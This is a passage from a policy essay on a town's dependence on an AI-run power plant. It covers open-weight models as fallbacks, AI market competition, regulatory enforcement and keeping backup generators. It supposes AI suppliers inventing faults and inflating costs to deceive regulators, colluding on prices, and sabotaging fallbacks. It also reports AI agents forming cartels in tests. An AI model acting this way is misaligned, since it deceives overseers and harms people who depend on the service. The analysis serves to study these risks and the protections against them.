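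The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. Using another general index, Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months since January. In cybersecurity the gap is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Developers may also have stronger models they have not released.

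An open model can serve as a fallback if it can do the job at all. If a closed model from last summer could run the town's plant safely, an open one probably can now. This would solve much of the problem for a town that owns its plant but rents the software.

Running the model is harder than downloading it. Kimi puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of about 19 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. Few places have chips to spare. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The town could rent the model from Moonshot at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), but then Moonshot could cut it off. And no model will run during a blackout unless its computers have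 their own power.

Open weights also put other people at risk, because nobody can take them back from criminals either. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which an open model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model developed the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

### Will competition do the work?

If several companies always offer good AI, customers may not need much protection from any one of them. Some economists and lawyers doubt that such competition will last because they think AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more question costs little, so the largest company can spread its training costs over the most customers. It also collects the most user data, which it can use to improve its model.

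Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that rivals can afford to enter the market because training costs are small compared with its size. They estimate that OpenAI brings in more than $10 billion on $1 billion of training costs and $5 billion of running costs. A rival that enters later can also spend less on training. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, but less than two years later DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million. That figure excludes DeepSeek's research costs, though Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now use the results. They add that user data matters less than it did, because models now improve mainly by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

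Open models were only a short way behind the leading closed models in 2026, which supports the view that customers could fall back on them if an AI supplier withheld necessities. However, some Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, so this fallback may depend on the companies it is supposed to replace.

Ramzanali and Rajan worry more about the leading companies. They cite estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that three companies received 88% of business spending on access to models in 2025. OpenAI led in 2023 with half the market, but had lost the lead by 2025. Goldstein and Salib would see healthy competition in this, but Ramzanali and Rajan describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which each leader can exploit its customers until the next one overtakes it. If models begin to improve themselves, a short lead could also become permanent.

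Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument so far about the market for models. But they deliberately leave out electricity, chips and cloud computing, and they accept that chips look much more concentrated. If twenty AI systems competed to run the town's only power plant, the town could replace the plant's operator more easily, but the plant's owner would still have a monopoly.

Several suppliers also offer little protection if they cooperate. Some of the AI agents in the vending-machine tests formed cartels by email. If ten power plants used copies of the same model, they might all set the same high price without exchanging messages.

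The two sides also disagree about regulation. Goldstein and Salib oppose treating AI companies as utilities, even if one becomes a monopolist. They argue that nobody can predict which technical approach will succeed, so a regulator that set quality standards would probably hold back better ideas. In their view, temporary profits reward the leader for innovating, and cheaper followers soon compete those profits away. They also doubt that a state-run AI developer would do well in an industry that already has so much private investment. These are reasonable arguments for leaving the market for models alone, since a substitute arrives within months, but they don't hold for a power plant that takes years to replace.

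### Who can punish the supplier?

A duty to supply works only if a regulator can detect violations, and detecting them was difficult even when people ran the power plants. FERC (2000) found clear evidence that California's electricity market gave sellers the opportunity to use market power, but could not reach definite conclusions about what any individual seller had done. Some sellers could also avoid California's price limits by sending power out of the state and bringing it back, which was known as "megawatt laundering". FERC responded by extending the limits across the West.

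A generator can avoid a duty to offer power by claiming that its plant has broken down. FERC's *Order Accepting in Part and Rejecting in Part Compliance Filings* describes how California's grid operator therefore proposed rules for closer control and reporting of outages. But if an AI supplier understands the plant far better than the inspectors do, it could invent a fault that they would not recognise as false. It could also exaggerate its costs. If it persuades the regulator that a year's power costs 90 to produce, the regulated price becomes 100.

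Suppose the regulated price is 30, and the supplier finds a way to charge 110, gaining 80 a year. If the regulator catches it one year in four, the fine has to exceed 320 to make cheating unprofitable on average. At one year in forty, the fine has to exceed 3,200, which may be more than the supplier owns.

Some rules would work even if the regulator understood very little. For example, the regulator could fine the supplier 200 for any year the power fails, whatever the reason. The hospital's meter would be enough evidence. If accidental breakdowns happen in one year out of twenty, the fines would cost an honest supplier 10 a year on average, and the regulated price would have to cover this. The regulator could also compare the plant's costs with those of similar plants, unless the same AI system runs them all.

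The supplier may still refuse to pay. A regulator's last resort is normally to shut a company down, but that would hurt the town much more than the supplier. At a price of 30, the town ends the year with 70. Without power it would end at −100, so a shutdown would cost the town 170 and the supplier only its profit of 10. The supplier knows this, so it has little reason to take the threat seriously. If the old generators still worked, a shutdown would cost the town just 30. Rules that compel supply are therefore much stronger when the buyer also has a fallback.

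A regulator might replace a supplier's management without stopping the service. When the British energy retailer Bulb failed in 2021, an administrator kept it running with government money, and its customers never lost their supply. The administrator still had Bulb's staff and systems, but a town whose plant was run by an AI system would need its own engineers, or another AI system that could take over without help from the first.

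These remedies work best against a company, which has money to lose and usually owns property that a court can seize. They are weaker against governments. A citizen can sue their own government or vote it out, but no regulator can fine a foreign one. Public ownership also transfers the power to withhold supplies without removing it. A ministry that takes over the plant to protect the town could later cut off the town for supporting the opposition.

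If the supplier is an AI system with its own goals, legal duties fall on its owner, who cannot carry them out after losing control of the system. Fines might influence an AI that needs money, but not one that already has everything it needs. A fallback source of supply is more reliable because it does not depend on the supplier's motives, though a rich enough supplier could still outbid a town for the fuel its fallback runs on.

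| Remedy | Company | Government | AI system with its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve | Works if the regulator can check costs and impose fines | Courts may enforce it at home, but not abroad | Binds only the owner, who may have lost control |
| Neutrality rule | Stops unfair treatment of one customer, but not high prices for all | Does not stop refusals that the law requires | Binds only the owner |
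| Compulsory licence | Works if another company can make the product | A foreign government may retaliate | Works if people can make the product without the AI |
| Requisition | Works if the town can also run the plant | Impossible abroad; at home, the government gains the power to withhold | Works only if people can take physical control and run the plant |
| Reserves and manual systems | Work while stocks and skills last | Work, but a foreign government may block new supplies | Work unless the AI outbids the town for fuel or sabotages them |
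| Second supplier or open-weight model | Works if it is independent of the first | Works if it is outside that government's control | Works if the two systems do not collude |

### Keeping the generators

People usually notice that they need a fallback when the supplier first makes an unreasonable demand, and by then it may be too late to build one. Suppose the town's generators are gone and new ones would take three years. Until then, a supplier making take-it-or-leave-it offers could charge almost 200 a year, instead of the almost 60 it could charge if the generators worked. If the town could find the money, it would pay an extra 420 over the three years. That would have covered 42 years of maintenance on the old generators, at 10 a year.

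The supplier can also interfere with a late attempt to rebuild by buying the parts, hiring the only engineers, or refusing to sell any more power unless the town cancels its order. Under an equal split, working generators would reduce the supplier's annual profit from 90 to 20, so it would have a strong reason to interfere.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people can delegate a great deal of work to AI and still keep the right to decide, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They lose control permanently only when none of these gives them a realistic way to regain it.

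Standby equipment is easy to cut from a budget because it looks wasteful in any year when nothing goes wrong. The town could avoid some of this pressure by making the supplier pay for the generators as a condition of connecting its plant. At a price of 40, the supplier would make 20 a year, so it could spend 10 on maintenance and keep the other 10. The town could also require the supplier to cut the power for one day each winter, on a date the council chooses, so that the hospital has to run without the plant. The town has to ask for these terms while the supplier still needs its permission, just as it has to seek promises from an AI while the AI is still weak.
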